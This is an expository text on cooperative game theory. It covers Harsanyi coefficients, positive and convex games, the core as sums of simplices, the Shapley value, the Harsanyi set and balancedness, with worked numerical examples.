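The plausibility of S is the probability that X has at least one member in S, which equals 1 − v(N∖S). Suspect 1 has plausibility 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. In terms of projects, one project comes up at random, and v(S) is the probability that S can carry it out without help.

Lower probabilities need not be belief functions. Suppose all we know about the three suspects is that each is guilty with probability at most 0.6. The lowest probability compatible with this is 0 for a single suspect and 0.4 for a pair, since the third suspect can account for at most 0.6. These values give the game in the three-player family with a = 0.4. Its coefficient for the whole set is −0.2, which cannot be a probability. Requiring non-negative masses therefore excludes some consistent and reasonable states of knowledge.

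Chateauneuf and Jaffray treated capacities in general. Besides the criterion for k-monotonicity, they showed which coefficients belong to a capacity. These must add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ m(L) ≥ 0, with the sum over all L such that i ∈ L ⊆ B,

for every set B and every i in B. This is the same criterion with |A| = 1, because the sum is what i adds to B∖{i}.

Their other main result concerns the probability distributions that dominate a capacity v, meaning those that give every event S at least the probability v(S). They proved that one can obtain every such distribution by dividing each coefficient among the members of its set. The proof uses David Gale's theorem on shipping goods through a network. According to Miranda and colleagues, Dempster and Shapley had already shown this for belief functions. Chateauneuf and Jaffray also proved that belief functions are the only capacities for which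 every such division gives a dominating distribution.

When a = 0.4, dividing the coefficients can give a distribution that does not dominate the capacity. If m(12) and m(13) go to suspect 1, and m(23) and m(N) go to suspect 2, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so suspects 2 and 3 together get 0.2 instead of the required 0.4. In game terms, the dominating distributions form the core of v, which contains all divisions of the coefficients only if the game is almost positive.

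The two fields use different conventions, which can cause confusion. Game theorists allow v(N) to be any number and usually care only about coalitions of two or more players. Asano and Kojima include ordinary monotonicity in the definition of a totally monotone game, which makes the coefficients of single players non-negative, but they note that other writers often omit it. "Totally monotone" means positive if monotonicity is included and almost positive if it is omitted. The game of negative water costs, for instance, is totally monotone only in the second sense.

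Dividing a game by a positive number keeps its coefficients non-negative. Dividing the water savings by their total of 1.6 million gives a belief function with masses 0.25 for AB, 0.25 for BC and 0.5 for ABC. Belief functions with v(N) = 1 are the weighted averages of unanimity games. *A Discrete Choquet Integral for Ordered Systems* (2011) drops this normalization and obtains the whole cone that the unanimity games generate. It also extends the idea to collections of sets that need not include every subset of N.

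### The product game

Some games are positive for reasons that one can see from their formula. Suppose each player i has a weight aᵢ ≥ 1 and multiplies the output of any group by this factor. Starting from an output of 1, a coalition gains

v(S) = Π aᵢ − 1, with the product over i in S.

Dehez (2023), in *Cooperative product games*, takes the idea from an unpublished memo by Rosales and subtracts 1 so that the empty coalition is worth 0. He suggests an application to health, where the players are factors that reinforce each other in causing a disease.

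To find the coefficients, write aᵢ = 1 + (aᵢ − 1) and multiply out. The product over S becomes a sum with one term for each subset T of S, namely the product of aᵢ − 1 over T. The empty subset contributes 1, which cancels the −1. Hence

m(T) = Π (aᵢ − 1), with the product over i in T.

Dehez's example has weights 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. The single players are worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and all three together are worth 1.52. The pairs have coefficients 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, and the triple has 0.04. Most of the total comes from the single players, and the rest comes from compounding.

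Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, prove the same formula and connect it with random sets. Let each device i in a network be active with probability pᵢ < 1, independently of the others, and set aᵢ = 1/(1 − pᵢ). Then aᵢ − 1 = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is the odds that device i is active. Up to a constant factor, v(S) is the probability that all active devices belong to S, given that at least one is active, so the product game is a constant multiple of a belief function.

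If some weights are below 1, negative coefficients can appear. Wei and Wei give the example of two players with weights 0.5 and 2, who are worth −0.5 and 1 alone but 0 together, so that a merger costs them 0.5. The differences show what happens in general. For any non-empty A,

Δ_A v(S) = Π (aᵢ − 1) · Π aⱼ, with i running over A and j over S.

If all weights lie between 0 and 1, the differences of even order are non-negative and those of odd order are non-positive. The game is then convex, because convexity depends only on differences of order 2. With three weights of 0.5, each pair has coefficient 0.25 and the triple has −0.125, so the game is convex but not 3-monotone. If all weights are 0, every non-empty coalition is worth −1, and the zero-normalization is the shared machine game |S| − 1.

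The product game also has the form v(S) = f(w(S)) considered earlier, with wᵢ = log aᵢ and f(t) = eᵗ − 1. For games of this form, Δ_A v(S) is an integral of the derivative of f of order |A|, so the game is k-monotone if the derivatives of orders 2 to k are non-negative. All derivatives of eᵗ − 1 are non-negative, but convexity of f guarantees this only for the second derivative. For example, v(S) = |S|^1.5 is convex, but the third derivative of t^1.5 is negative and each triple has a coefficient of about −0.29. The game |S|³ is positive, with coefficients 1, 6 and 6 for coalitions of one, two and three players and 0 for larger ones.

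### The airport game

In the airport game, planes of different sizes share a runway, and a coalition's cost is that of the runway its largest plane needs:

c(S) = the largest cᵢ among the members i of S.

Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, give an example with costs of 5, 8 and 8. Any plane needs the first stretch of runway, which costs 5, and only planes 2 and 3 need the remaining stretch, which costs 3. Let ū_T be the game worth 1 for every coalition that contains at least one member of T, and 0 for the others. Then

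c = 5ū₁₂₃ + 3ū₂₃.

The dual of a game v assigns v(N) − v(N∖S) to each coalition S. The dual of ū_T is the unanimity game u_T, because removing S removes all need for a stretch of runway exactly when S contains everyone who uses it. The dual of the airport game is therefore

c*(S) = c(N) − c(N∖S) = 5u₁₂₃(S) + 3u₂₃(S).

This game is positive. Its worth c*(S) is the cost saved if S leaves, which is also the minimum S must pay in the second description of the core of the water example. For n planes with costs c₁ ≤ … ≤ cₙ and c₀ = 0, the coalition {i, …, n} has coefficient cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ in the dual, and all other coalitions have coefficient 0.

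The choice of game matters, because the savings Σ cᵢ − c(S) from the same runway are convex but usually not positive. Multiplying out the games ū_T shows that a coalition L of two or more planes has coefficient

m(L) = (−1)^|L| · (the smallest cᵢ among the members of L).

In the example, the pairs have coefficients 5, 5 and 8, and the triple has −5. If all costs are 1, the game is the shared machine game again. The dual game describes the same runway with at most n nonzero coefficients, all positive.

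Márkus and colleagues extend the analysis to irrigation ditches that branch like a tree. Each section of a ditch contributes its cost times ū_T, where T is the set of users who get their water through it, so the dual is again positive. Not every positive game is the dual of such a game. A tree with two users has only two sections, so the dual has at most two non-zero coefficients and cannot be a game such as u₁ + u₂ + u₁₂.

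Dehez also lists river games, queueing games and liability games as positive. In a river game, states along a river share its water. If separated groups gain nothing from each other, because the states between them would take the water, only coalitions of consecutive states can have non-zero coefficients. When R is the set of states between i and j, the convexity inequality for i and j then has only one term that can be non-zero, the coefficient of the stretch from i to j, so a convex game of this kind is almost positive. Queueing games are about sharing the cost of waiting, and liability games are about dividing compensation among several parties who caused a loss.

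### Every game as a difference of two positive games

Few games are positive, but two positive games are enough to build any game. Separate the coefficients of v by sign and define

v⁺ = Σ max(m(T), 0) u_T and v⁻ = Σ max(−m(T), 0) u_T, with the sums over all non-empty T.

The games v⁺ and v⁻ are both positive, and v = v⁺ − v⁻. Since positive games are convex, every game is also a difference of two convex games. For the three-player majority game, v⁺ assigns 1 to each pair and 3 to the set of all three players, and v⁻ = 2u_N.

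Every game v is a difference v⁺ − v⁻ of two positive games, so two linear rules for dividing v(N) that agree on all positive games agree on every game. The core is not linear in this sense, and subtracting a division in the core of v⁻ from one in the core of v⁺ need not give a division in the core of v. In an example from Dehez's 2024 paper, single players are worth 0, the pairs 12, 13 and 23 are worth 1, 1 and 2, and all three players are worth 3. The only negative coefficient is m(N) = −1, so v⁺ is worth 4 for all three players and v⁻ = u_N. The division (2, 2, 0) is in the core of v⁺ and (0, 1, 0) is in the core of v⁻. Their difference (2, 1, 0) is not in the core of v, because players 2 and 3 would receive only 1 together and could earn 2 on their own.

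The two parts can also be far larger than the game. For the shared machine game with ten players, v⁺(N) = 511 and v⁻(N) = 502, although v(N) = 9 and v is already convex. If the parts only need to be convex, they can be smaller. Every pairwise difference of the game |S|² equals 2, so adding a large enough multiple of it to v gives a convex game, and v is that game minus the multiple. For the majority game, whose lowest pairwise difference is −1, half of |S|² is enough.

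## The core and the Shapley value in terms of the coefficients

The definition of the core has one inequality for each coalition, more than a thousand for ten players, and the shape of the core is hard to see from it. For convex games, we can write down the corners of the core directly and use the coefficients to build it from simple pieces.

### Marginal vectors

Suppose the players join one at a time and each receives what their arrival adds. If S_k is the coalition of the first k players, the k-th player receives v(S_k) − v(S_(k−1)). These payoffs form the marginal vector for that order. The first k players receive v(S_k) in total, so all n payoffs sum to v(N). There are n! orders, but different orders can give the same vector. In the three-player family, the first firm to join gets 0, the second gets a and the third gets 1 − a, so the marginal vectors are the rearrangements of (0, a,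 1 − a).

A game is convex exactly when all its marginal vectors lie in the core, and in that case they are the vertices of the core. Grabisch lists the people who proved parts of this theorem. Dempster (1967) showed that the marginal vectors of a belief function are vertices of its core. Shapley (1971) proved that the marginal vectors of any convex game are the vertices of its core, and Jack Edmonds (1970) found the same vertices while working on submodular functions in combinatorial optimization. Ichiishi (1981) proved the converse, that a game is convex if all its marginal vectors lie in the core.

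Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, gives a short proof that the marginal vectors of a convex game lie in the core. Let x be the marginal vector for any order of the players, and let S be any coalition. When a member i of S arrives, the players already present include all earlier members of S. By convexity, i adds at least as much to everyone present as to the earlier members of S alone. Summed over the members of S, the contributions to everyone present total x(S) and the contributions to the earlier members of S alone total v(S), so x(S) ≥ v(S).

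The marginal vector is a vertex because it is the only division with x(S_k) = v(S_k) for every k. If it were the midpoint of two core divisions, both would satisfy these n equations, so both would equal it. A convex game's core has no other vertices, because the core of any game lies in the convex hull of the marginal vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. The proof of this inclusion, at the end of the section, uses the Lovász extension.

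For the converse, take two coalitions S and T. Let the members of S∩T arrive first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T, and then everyone else. The marginal vector x for this order gives S∩T, S and S∪T exactly their worths, so

x(T) = x(S∪T) + x(S∩T) − x(S) = v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) − v(S).

If x is in the core, then x(T) ≥ v(T), which is the convexity inequality for S and T.

The convexity inequalities also measure the edges of the core. Suppose i and then j arrive directly after a coalition R. If they swap places, i gains

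[v(R∪{i, j}) − v(R∪{j})] − [v(R∪{i}) − v(R)] = Δ_ij v(R),

j loses the same amount, and nobody else's payoff changes. In a convex game the two vectors are the ends of an edge, or the same point if the difference is zero. By the difference identity, the amount that passes between i and j along this edge is the sum of m({i, j}∪K) over K ⊆ R. Convexity therefore means that no edge has a negative length.

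At a = 0.6 the marginal vectors of the three-player family are the rearrangements of (0, 0.6, 0.4), the same six as at a = 0.4. The game is not convex, and none of these vectors lies in the core, because the firms that arrive first and third receive only 0.4 together but could save 0.6 as a pair. The core still contains the equal division. Grabisch knows of no general description of the core's vertices for games that are not convex, but Jean Derks and Jeroen Kuipers proved that the core never has more than n! of them.

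### The core as a sum of simplices

The core of the unanimity game u_T consists of all ways of dividing 1 among the members of T with no negative shares. If T has two or more members, every player must receive at least 0, because each is worth 0 alone. The members of T must together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for anyone else. The core is therefore the simplex Δ_T, which is a point if T has one member, a line segment if it has two, a triangle if it has three and a tetrahedron if it has four.

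To combine these cores, define the Minkowski sum of two sets of divisions as the set of all x + y with x in one and y in the other. As we saw for cones of games, core(v) + core(w) always lies in core(v + w). If v and w are convex, the two are equal. For each order, the marginal vector of v + w is the sum of those of v and w, so every vertex of core(v + w) belongs to core(v) + core(w), and therefore so does every average of these vertices. For a positive game this gives

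core(v) = Σ m(T)Δ_T, with the sum over all non-empty T.

The formula also holds for almost positive games, where a negative m(i) only shifts the set. In the water example, the core is the sum of a segment of size 0.4 for A and B, a segment of size 0.4 for B and C, and a triangle of size 0.8. Every division in the core comes from each of these groups dividing its own coefficient among its members.

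Convex games are also as far as this additivity extends. Béal, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Axiomatic characterizations of the core without consistency*, prove that if the core is additive on a set of games that contains all the positive ones, every game in the set is convex. Let v be such a game, and write v + u = w with u and w positive. For given S and T, take an order that starts with S∩T and continues with the rest of S∪T. The marginal vector of w lies in the core of w, so by additivity it is x + y with x in core(u) and y in core(v). It gives S∩T and S∪T exactly their worths in w, so y must give them exactly their worths in v. Each player appears in S and T together as often as in S∪T and S∩T together, so

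y(S) + y(T) = v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

The left-hand side is at least v(S) + v(T), because y is in the core of v. The game v is therefore convex.

After zero-normalization, the core of any superadditive game is the intersection, over all coalitions B, of the sums of simplices v(B)Δ_B + (v(N) − v(B))Δ_N. Each sum is the set of divisions of v(N) that satisfy x(B) ≥ v(B) and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every player, because these are the divisions in which the members of B first divide v(B) among themselves and all players then divide the rest. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) proves this description of the core for a slightly larger class of games and leaves open which polytopes can arise as such intersections.

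### Moving the negative coefficients to the other side

A simplex cannot have a negative size, so the sum formula does not apply directly when a coefficient is negative. We can, however, use the positive games v⁺ and v⁻ again. Since v + v⁻ = v⁺, additivity gives, for every convex game v,

core(v) + core(v⁻) = core(v⁺).

In the three-player family, any two firms must together receive at least a, so no firm can receive more than 1 − a. The core is the triangle of all non-negative divisions of 1, minus the corners where a firm would exceed this limit. The table shows the core at three values of a.

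| a | Coefficient of N | Core | Vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | regular hexagon | (0, 1/3, 2/3), (0, 2/3, 1/3), (1/3, 0, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0), (2/3, 0, 1/3), (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | hexagon with long and short sides | (0, 0.4, 0.6), (0, 0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | triangle | (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

If we measure a side by the amount that passes between two firms along it, the sides alternate between a and 1 − 2a. At a = 1/3 the core is the sum of the three segments for the pairs and nothing else. At a = 0.4 the equation reads

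core(v) + 0.2Δ₁₂₃ = 0.4Δ₁₂ + 0.4Δ₁₃ + 0.4Δ₂₃.

The right-hand side is a regular hexagon with sides of 0.4. The core has sides of 0.4 and 0.2, and adding the small triangle lengthens each short side by 0.2. At a = 1/2 the short sides have length zero, so the core is a triangle that points the opposite way from Δ₁₂₃, with its corners at the midpoints of the large triangle's sides.

To solve the equation for core(v), we need a suitable kind of subtraction. The Minkowski difference A ⊖ B is the set of all z for which the shifted copy z + B fits entirely inside A. Danilov and Koshevoy (2000), in *Cores of Cooperative Games, Superdifferentials of Functions, and the Minkowski Difference*, prove that

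core(v) = core(v₁) ⊖ core(v₂)

whenever v = v₁ − v₂ and both v₁ and v₂ are convex, even if v is not. There is also an elementary proof. The shifted copy z + core(v₂) fits inside core(v₁) exactly when z(N) = v₁(N) − v₂(N) and z(S) + y(S) ≥ v₁(S) for every S and every y in core(v₂). Since v₂ is convex, the smallest possible value of y(S) is v₂(S), which a marginal vector attains if S arrives first. The condition becomes z(S) ≥ v₁(S) − v₂(S) = v(S), so z is in the core of v.

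For the majority game, this means fitting a triangle of size 2 into a hexagon with vertices at the rearrangements of (0, 1, 2). All payoffs in the hexagon lie between 0 and 2. The only shift z that keeps all three corners of the triangle in this range is (0, 0, 0), but the entries of z must add up to 1, so the triangle does not fit and the core is empty.

Even when a game has negative coefficients, its core can sometimes be written as a sum of simple shapes, with no subtraction. At a = 0.4, the core is the sum of three segments of size 0.2 and a reversed triangle with vertices (0.2, 0.2, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.2, 0.2). The core of every convex 3-additive game is a sum of segments, triangles and reversed triangles. Grabisch and Tiwary find similar sums for all k-additive games that are (k − 1)-monotone. For these games, a linear program whose size grows like n^k can decide whether a division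 is in the core without checking all 2ⁿ coalitions.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value selects a single division for every game. Shapley's axioms require the payoffs to add up to v(N), null players to receive nothing, interchangeable players to receive the same amount, and the payoffs in v + w to be those in v plus those in w. In the game m(T)u_T the players outside T are null and the members of T are interchangeable, so each member receives m(T)/|T|. Adding these games together gives

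φᵢ(v) = Σ m(T)/|T|, with the sum over all T that contain i.

For the dual of the airport game with runway costs 5, 8 and 8, the formula divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the planes that use it. Plane 1 pays 5/3, and planes 2 and 3 each pay 5/3 + 3/2, or about 3.17.

The Shapley value is also the average of all n! marginal vectors. Both are linear in v, so it is enough to compare them for u_T. There the marginal vector gives 1 to the last member of T to arrive, and each member arrives last in 1/|T| of the orders. Player i joins a given coalition S in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the orders, which gives the more familiar formula

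φᵢ(v) = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all S that lack i.

Owen derived the Shapley value from his polynomial. If every player joins with probability t, the polynomial's derivative with respect to xᵢ is the sum of m(T)t^(|T|−1) over all T that contain i. Integrating this sum from t = 0 to t = 1 divides each coefficient m(T) by |T|, which gives player i's Shapley value.

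In a convex game all the marginal vectors lie in the core. The core contains every average of its points, so it contains the Shapley value. The water example has these marginal vectors, in millions:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, C, A | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
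| Average | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The coefficients give the same result with less work. B receives half of each of the two coefficients equal to 0.4, and a third of the coefficient equal to 0.8. After these savings, A, B and C pay about 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03 million.

The marginal vector (0, 1.6, 0) occurs twice, so the core is a pentagon. Dehez warns that the Shapley value can differ from the simple average of the vertices when marginal vectors coincide. Here the simple average would give B only 0.48 million and the other two 0.56 million each, even though neither can save anything without B.

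If a game is not convex, its Shapley value can lie outside a non-empty core. In the earlier game with one seller and two buyers, the coefficients are 1 for the seller with either buyer and −1 for all three. The Shapley value gives the seller 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each buyer 1/6. The core contains only the division that gives the seller everything, because if either buyer received something, the seller and the other buyer could do better on their own.

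### All ways of dividing the coefficients

The members of a coalition could also divide its coefficient unequally. For each coalition T, choose non-negative shares p_T(i) for its members that add up to 1, and let

xᵢ = Σ p_T(i)m(T), with the sum over all T that contain i.

If m(T) is negative, the members of T share a loss. The divisions that result from all possible ways of sharing the coefficients form the Harsanyi set, or selectope. Dehez credits it to Valery Vasil'ev and, independently, to Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and S. Sorensen, all in the 1970s. In *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000), Derks, Hans Haller and Hans Peters describe it using selectors. A selector assigns each coalition's entire coefficient to one of its members, and the Harsanyi set is the convex hull of the resulting payoff vectors.

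Every marginal vector comes from a selector. Player i's marginal contribution is the sum of the coefficients of all coalitions that contain i and otherwise only players who arrived earlier, so the marginal vector assigns each coefficient to the last member of its coalition to arrive. The convex hull of the marginal vectors, known as the Weber set, therefore lies in the Harsanyi set.

Weighted Shapley values divide every coefficient in proportion to fixed positive weights wᵢ, so that p_T(i) = wᵢ/w(T). They too are averages of marginal vectors, taken over a random order of arrival. We draw the last player with probabilities proportional to the weights, then the second-to-last from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. The probability that i arrives last among the members of T is then wᵢ/w(T). Limits of these values as some weights go to 0 also count as weighted values. These limits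 include the marginal vector of each order, which we approach by giving each player a far larger weight than the players before it.

Dehez's liability games show the difference between weights and free shares. Several people harm a victim one after another, and the additional damage dᵢ requires the actions of everyone from 1 to i, so v = Σ dᵢ u_{1, …, i}. A court that divides each dᵢ separately among persons 1 to i chooses n(n − 1)/2 numbers, whereas one that assigns weights for negligence chooses only n − 1, because only the ratios of the weights matter.

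For every game, Dehez gives the chain

core ⊆ weighted Shapley values ⊆ Weber set ⊆ Harsanyi set.

Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Shapley proved the inclusion on the left in 1992. None of the inclusions requires superadditivity. If the game is superadditive, every division in the Weber set also gives each player at least what that player is worth alone, because no player's marginal contribution is lower than that.

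The core and the Weber set are equal exactly when the game is convex, by the theorem on marginal vectors. The weighted values then fill the same set. Convexity also determines how the weights affect the payoffs. Owen noticed that a higher weight can lower a player's payoff, and Monderer and colleagues showed that this never happens in a convex game but can happen in every other game. In the majority game, a player with weight w, facing two players with weight 1, receives

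2w/(w + 1) − 2w/(w + 2).

This is 1/3 for w = 1 but 0.3 for w = 3. A higher weight makes a late arrival more likely, and the last player to arrive adds nothing.

The core and the Harsanyi set are equal exactly when the game is almost positive. Suppose first that the game is almost positive. In any division of the coefficients, the members of a coalition S receive the full coefficients of all coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S). They also receive nonnegative shares of the coefficients of coalitions that only partly overlap S. So x(S) ≥ v(S), and every division in the Harsanyi set is in the core. By the chain, the core is also contained in the Harsanyi set.

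Now suppose that m(T) < 0 for some T with two or more members, and let S be T without one of its members. We can assign all of m(T) to members of S, and assign the coefficient of every other coalition not contained in S to one of its members outside S. This division gives x(S) = v(S) + m(T) < v(S), so it is not in the core. Dehez credits this direction of the theorem to Hammer, Peled and Sorensen.

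The division (0.8, 0.2, 0) from the example of the three suspects is of this kind, with a = 0.4. For this a, the Harsanyi set is the hexagon whose vertices are the rearrangements of (−0.2, 0.4, 0.8). The core lies in its interior, since a firm's payoff ranges from −0.2 to 0.8 in the Harsanyi set but only from 0 to 0.6 in the core.

### Shares that fall as coalitions grow

Shares are monotonic if no member's share rises when a coalition grows. Shares that come from a random order of arrival are monotonic, because p_T(i) is then the probability that i arrives last among the members of T, and enlarging T cannot raise this probability.

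Thisse and Billot, in *How to share when context matters* (2005), show that a system of shares produces averages of marginal vectors exactly when the shares come from a random order, as in the theory of probabilistic choice. According to Dehez, they also claim that monotonic shares produce exactly the core if the game is convex. Dehez shows in his 2015 paper that this is true for three players but false for four.

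For three players the proof uses the inequalities for the coefficients. Zero-normalize the game. Monotonic shares in a convex game give player 1

x₁ ≥ p₁₂₃(1) · [m(12) + m(13) + m(123)] ≥ 0,

because the pairs have non-negative coefficients and player 1's share in each pair is at least p₁₂₃(1). For players 1 and 2 together,

x₁ + x₂ − v(12) ≥ p₁₂₃(1) · [m(13) + m(123)] + p₁₂₃(2) · [m(23) + m(123)] ≥ 0,

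where the brackets are two of the sums that convexity makes non-negative. Superadditivity is enough for the single player, but the pair needs convexity.

Dehez's counterexample is the shared machine game v(S) = |S| − 1 with four players, where pairs have coefficient 1, triples −1 and the whole group 1. Player 4 has a share of 0.7 in each pair, shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 in the triples, and 0.4 in the whole group. The others divide the rest, also monotonically. Player 4 receives

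2.1 − 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.1,

which leaves 1.9 for the other three, who are worth 2 on their own.

No random order could produce these shares. In this game a player adds 0 if they arrive first and 1 otherwise, so an average of marginal vectors pays each player 1 minus their probability of arriving first. A payoff of 1.1 would require that probability to be −0.1. Vasil'ev found the condition that rules this out, which is that certain alternating sums of each player's shares must be non-negative. In a random order, these sums would be the probabilities that the player arrives directly after each possible group. Shares that satisfy the condition always give a division in the Weber set, and hence in the core if the game is convex.

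With five players, monotonic shares can give a player less than they would get alone. In another of Dehez's convex games, player 1 is worth 0 alone and belongs to four pairs with coefficient 1 and six triples with coefficient −1. Player 1 has a share of 0.1 in each of these ten coalitions and no share in any larger one, and so receives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Dehez (2026), *Comment on "How to share when context matters"*, lists further errors and shortcomings in the article.

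### Axioms for the core

Shapley's axioms single out one division for each game. Similar axioms single out the core if a rule may assign a set of divisions to each game. Béal and colleagues use five:

- **Efficiency:** every division adds up to v(N).
- **Individual rationality:** every player receives at least v(i).
- **Null players:** a null player receives 0.
- **Additivity:** the set for v + w is the Minkowski sum of the sets for v and w.
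- **Unanimity:** in the game u_T, any member of T may receive the whole amount of 1.

On any cone of convex games that contains all the positive games, the core is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. For a multiple of u_T, the first three axioms allow only divisions among the members of T, and by unanimity and additivity, the rule includes the corners of the simplex of these divisions. Additivity extends this to sums of unanimity games. For any convex game v, there are positive games u and w with v + u = w. By additivity, the rule must then include every marginal vector of v and exclude everything outside the core. Because the domain is a cone, v is also a sum of smaller multiples of itself, so by additivity the rule includes all weighted averages of the marginal vectors.

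Each axiom is necessary. Without unanimity, the rule could select the Shapley value alone. Without the null-player axiom, it could allow every division that gives each player at least v(i). The set of games also has to be a cone. Béal and colleagues add one convex game to the positive games, and its core is a triangle, like the one at a = 1/2. A rule that assigns only the sides of the triangle to this game, and the core to every other game, still satisfies all five axioms.

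Dehez shows that, on the class of positive games, the core is the largest rule that satisfies all the axioms except unanimity. His argument does not extend to convex games with negative coefficients, because subtracting each division of v⁻ from each division of v⁺ produces the whole Harsanyi set.

### The Lovász extension

The Lovász extension, which has a minimum in place of each product in the game's polynomial, also connects the coefficients with the core. For any list of numbers y₁, …, yₙ its value is

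f(y) = Σ m(T) · (the smallest yᵢ among the members of T), with the sum over all non-empty T.

If yᵢ is 1 for the members of S and 0 for everyone else, the smallest value in T is 1 exactly when T ⊆ S, so f(y) = v(S). For other lists, arrange the players so that y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ yₙ. The smallest value in T then belongs to its last member in this order. Collecting the coefficients by last member gives

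f(y) = Σ yᵢxᵢ, where x is the marginal vector for this order.

For the three-player family, f(y) is a times the middle value plus 1 − a times the smallest.

Now let z be any division in the core. Grouping the terms by the coalitions S_k of the first k players,

Σ yᵢzᵢ = (y₁ − y₂)z(S₁) + … + (yₙ₋₁ − yₙ)z(Sₙ₋₁) + yₙz(N).

No bracket is negative, z(S_k) ≥ v(S_k), and z(N) = v(N), so replacing each z(S_k) by v(S_k) cannot increase the right-hand side. The replacement gives f(y), so Σ yᵢzᵢ ≥ f(y).

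This proves that the core lies in the Weber set, which is the convex hull of the marginal vectors. If a core division z were outside the Weber set, some list y would make Σ yᵢzᵢ smaller than Σ yᵢmᵢ for every marginal vector m. This is impossible, because Σ yᵢzᵢ is at least f(y), and f(y) equals Σ yᵢmᵢ for one of the marginal vectors.

It also explains why f is concave exactly when the game is convex. If the game is convex, all marginal vectors lie in the core, so f(y) is the smallest value of Σ yᵢxᵢ over all marginal vectors x. A minimum of linear functions is concave. Conversely, suppose f is concave. Doubling y doubles f(y), so concavity gives f(y + z) ≥ f(y) + f(z). Let y be 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, and let z be 1 on T and 0 elsewhere. Then y + z is 2 on S∩T, 1 on the rest of S∪T and 0 elsewhere, so f(y + z) = v(S∪T) + v(S∩T). The inequality becomes v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), which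 is the definition of convexity.

Suppose the evidence is that each of three suspects is guilty with probability at most 0.6, which is the case a = 0.4 read as a lower probability. If a bet pays 10, 5 or 0 depending on which suspect is guilty, its lowest expected payoff compatible with the evidence is f(y) = 0.4 · 5 + 0.6 · 0 = 2.

The same ordering argument shows that the Shapley value of a convex game is the Steiner point of its core. The Steiner point of a polytope is the average, over uniformly random directions y, of the point x in the polytope that minimizes Σ yᵢxᵢ. For the core of a convex game, this point is the marginal vector for the order that sorts y, and all n! orders are equally likely, so the average is the Shapley value. *The Shapley value of TU games* (Pechersky, 2012) extends this to every game by writing it as a difference v = v₁ − v₂ of convex games. The Shapley value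 of v is then the Steiner point of core(v₁) minus that of core(v₂), even when the core of v is empty.

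## Balanced, totally balanced and exact games

Convexity guarantees a non-empty core, but superadditivity does not, as the majority game shows. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a necessary and sufficient condition for the core to be non-empty.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Suppose each player has one unit of time and can divide it among several coalitions. If coalition S works for a fraction λ_S of the time, every player's fractions must add up to 1:

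Σ λ_S = 1 for every player i, with the sum over all S that contain i.

Balancing weights are non-negative numbers, one for each coalition, such that the weights of the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1. The coalitions with a positive weight form a balanced collection. Any partition of the player set N is a balanced collection in which every coalition has weight 1. With three players, the three pairs also form a balanced collection, with weight 1/2 each, because each player belongs to two pairs.

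If a coalition earns its worth in proportion to the time it works, such a timetable earns Σ λ_S v(S) in total. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable earns more than the grand coalition:

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balancing weights.

Games that satisfy this condition are called balanced. Suppose a game has a core division x, and replace each v(S) in the sum by x(S), which is at least as large. Each xᵢ then has a total weight of 1, so the new sum is x(N) = v(N), and the game is balanced. Conversely, suppose a game is balanced, and consider the payments y that give every coalition other than N at least its worth. By linear programming duality, the smallest total y(N) among these payments equals the largest value of Σ λ_S v(S) over timetables that do not use N. This value is at most v(N) because the game is balanced, so taking a payment with the smallest total and giving the remainder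 of v(N) to any one player produces a core division.

Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *On Concavification and Convex Games*, express the theorem geometrically. They place each coalition S at the point that gives its members equal shares of 1, and plot the average worth per member, v(S)/|S|, above that point. The core is non-empty exactly when the lowest concave surface on or above these heights passes through the height for N. In the three-player family, the pairs have height a/2 and N has height 1/3. The point for N is the average of the points for the pairs, so the surface there has height at least a/2. The core is therefore empty if a > 2/3. If a ≤ 2/3, the equal division is in the core.

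It is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. They have at most n members, and their weights are unique. *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (Kroupa and Studený, 2018) lists 5 of them for three players and 41 for four, excluding the collection that consists of N alone. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) describes an algorithm that has generated them for up to seven players.

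### Balancedness in terms of the coefficients

The coefficient m(T) appears once in v(N) and once in v(S) for every S that contains T. The Bondareva–Shapley condition therefore becomes

Σ m(T) · (1 − Σ λ_S) ≥ 0,

with the outer sum over all non-empty T and the inner sum over all S ⊇ T.

The inner sum is the fraction of time that all members of T work in the same coalition, so the bracket is the fraction of project T that the timetable loses. The bracket cannot be negative, because every coalition that contains T also contains each member i of T, and the weights of all coalitions containing i add up to 1. If T = {i}, the inner sum is 1 and the bracket is zero.

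For three players, the partition into {1} and {2, 3} gives the crossing sum m(12) + m(13) + m(123), as in superadditivity. The partition into single players gives the sum of all four coefficients of coalitions with two or more players. The three pairs give a new kind of inequality:

½[m(12) + m(13) + m(23)] + m(123) ≥ 0.

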